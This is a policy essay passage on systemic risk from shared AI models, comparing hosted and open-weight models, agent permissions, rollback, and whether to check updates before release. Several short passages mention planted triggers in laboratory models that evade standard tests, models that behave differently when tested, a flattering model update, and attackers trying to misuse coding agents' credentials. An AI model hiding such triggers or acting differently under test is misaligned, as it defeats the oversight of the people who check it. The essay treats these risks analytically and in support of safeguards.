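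*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate how far the models share faults. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on how each event turned out. But the models did pick the same wrong answers on the leaderboard, which this effect alone can't explain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers may overstate how varied a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

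This evidence is about wrong answers, so it is more relevant to shared misjudgement than to sudden collapse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* gives the example of many firms misjudging the same risks because their models share a weakness. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) describe a workshop where participants raised the same concern about similar models from different vendors. They also warned of single points of failure if firms depended on a few critical vendors. Variation between a hosted model's answers doesn't matter if the model goes offline, because nobody can use it.

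### Reach, permissions and time

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached ChatGPT's users within two days, so a supplier can change a hosted model for almost everyone at once. The second premise therefore holds for most users of hosted models, but not for users of open-weight ones.

Wide permissions are less common, at least in finance. The backdoor in M.E.Doc could start any program on a customer's computer, while a chatbot that only answers questions can't delete a customer's files, however its supplier changes it. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that financial institutions seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that AI use did not yet pose a systemic risk but was changing quickly, according to The Corporate Law Journal.

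Other industries have gone further. Many programmers let coding agents run commands with the programmers' credentials, which is why the attackers who altered Nx in 2025 tried to use those agents. Banks may follow, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that agents may act on their own across several systems, and that firms could suffer related failures even if their models differ.

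Customers have more control over permissions than over the other conditions. A company can let an agent read its files without letting it change them, or require a person to approve each payment. A faulty model update can't remove these limits if the company enforces them outside the model. M.E.Doc's customers had little protection of this kind on the computers that ran the program, because its updates could change the program itself.

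Only some kinds of fault can stay hidden. The faults in GPT-4o and Grok were visible within days, while some planted triggers in laboratory models survived later training and did not show up in standard tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. No planted trigger is publicly known to have caused harm in a major commercial model, so there is better evidence that the fourth premise could hold than that it describes current systems.

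To respond in time, people have to notice a fault and then stop it. The supplier of a hosted model can switch it off from one place, whereas Maersk needed more than two hours to disconnect its network. Noticing a fault can take longer. In July 2025, xAI's staff found the problem with Grok up to 13 hours after the change. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the warning that agents' greater autonomy gives people less opportunity to intervene. The fifth premise is therefore likely to hold for agents that act quickly without supervision, and much less likely to hold for a chatbot whose answers people read before acting on them.

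### What a supplier can take back

The supplier of a hosted model can restore an earlier version for everyone, but as with GPT-4o, this doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done. Suppose 10,000 companies each use an agent that takes 20 actions an hour, and after an update one action in 1,000 deletes something it shouldn't. If the supplier takes 13 hours to notice and then restores the old version at once, the agents will have made 2,600 harmful deletions.

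Rollback works well when a model has become unpleasant or inaccurate. It helps much less when an agent has moved money or published secrets, because restoring the earlier model doesn't reverse those actions. A company with good backups can recover a file that an agent deleted, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential e-mail to a customer.

Open-weight models have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

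| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change every copy | Supplier, or an intruder in its systems | Nobody |
| Withdrawal of a faulty version | Possible for all users | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
| Delivery of a fix | To everyone at once | Only to people who install it |
| Effect of the supplier going offline | Users lose the model | Existing copies keep working |
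| Removal of safeguards | Harder | Easier |

An intruder who altered the official download of an open-weight model would affect people who downloaded it afterwards, but not those who already had a copy. Having a copy is therefore good protection against an attack like the one on M.E.Doc, but not against a fault that was in the model from the start, because every copy would have it. Bengio and colleagues note that websites such as Hugging Face can keep a dangerous model from many casual users by removing it, but determined users can keep their copies or find another source.

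Few attackers have the resources of Russian military intelligence, which should make attacks like NotPetya rare, but harm can spread through trusted software without such an attacker. Criminals altered LiteLLM twice in 2026, and CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers by mistake in 2024. Shared failures are therefore more likely than one would expect from counting hostile states. Accidental failures may do less damage, however. CrowdStrike's customers could recover by deleting one file, while NotPetya's victims had no such simple repair.

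Financial authorities are preparing for deliberate attacks as well as accidents. In August, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, calling for resilience among critical outside technology suppliers. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also wanted firms to be able to restore their systems on empty machines, as Maersk had to after NotPetya.

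The letter's most immediate concern was that AI would increase cyber risk, for instance by helping attackers find security holes, so only part of it is about faults in the AI models that banks use. Martin also describes a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register that closely resembles NotPetya, in which attackers overwrite hard drives in financial infrastructure and the systems take years to restore.

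### Releasing first or checking first

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the view that developers should normally be free to release new technology and that society should deal with problems if they appear. He allows an exception where someone can make a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm.

There are good reasons to apply this approach to AI. Real use can reveal faults that testing misses. A flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's release tests, but users noticed the flattery within days. Delay also does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients a better diagnostic tool would have helped if a review had not held it up. And rules go out of date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules based on how much computing power developers use to train a model. Such rules don't count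 the computing power a model uses while answering, which developers can now also increase to improve results.

Supporters of rapid release can also cite the theory of monoculture. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a long approval process more easily than a new competitor. If compulsory checks drove small suppliers out, more organisations would depend on the remaining few, and a fault that got past the checks would affect more of them.

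Those who want checks before release reply that later correction works only if the harm can still be corrected. NotPetya infected 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds, and no developer can recall an open-weight model. Geer and colleagues made the general argument in 2003 that governments should act before a disaster if society could not tolerate the failure. They wrote that "You should not have to wait until people die" before dealing with risks on this scale.

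Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention. Merck reached its last settlement with its insurers more than six years after the attack, and many AI cases could be harder. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility. If suppliers don't expect to pay for all the harm they cause, they have too little reason to prevent it. A supplier that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

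The disagreement depends largely on how much of the harm someone can reverse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an update causes a delay costing $10 million, a bad update would do $2 billion of damage, and the check would catch half of all bad updates. If none of the damage is reversible, the check is worthwhile when more than one update in 100 is bad. If a quick rollback could prevent or repair 95 percent of the damage, the check is worthwhile only when more than one update in five is bad. Someone could therefore reasonably want a check for an agent that makes payments but not for a chatbot's new tone of voice.

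Checks can also fail. SolarWinds signed and released a backdoor without knowing it, and a model with a planted trigger could pass every ordinary test. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well current methods of managing AI risk work in practice. This lack of evidence weakens the case for making any particular check compulsory.

Governments can also be slow to use powers they already have. Britain created a system for supervising outside suppliers that are critical to its financial sector. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the system's powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A minister expected the government to decide later that year which companies to supervise first.

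Some measures lie between immediate release and prior approval. A supplier can give a new model to a small group first. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers can do this before publishing a model's weights, while they can still change their minds. Customers can keep an agent's permissions narrow until it has worked well for some time. With both measures, faults can show up in real use while the number of people or systems they can affect is limited.

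Thierer's exception for serious harm would allow compulsory checks in some cases, so much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. He would require critics to show that a release is dangerous, while the other side would require the supplier to show that it is acceptably safe. The supplier should have to show this for open-weight models with dangerous abilities and for updates to agents that can delete data or move money at many companies, because it has the best access to the model before release and neither its customers nor the courts can reliably undo the damage afterwards. A small first release and a quick rollback will usually be enough for a change in how a chatbot phrases its answers.
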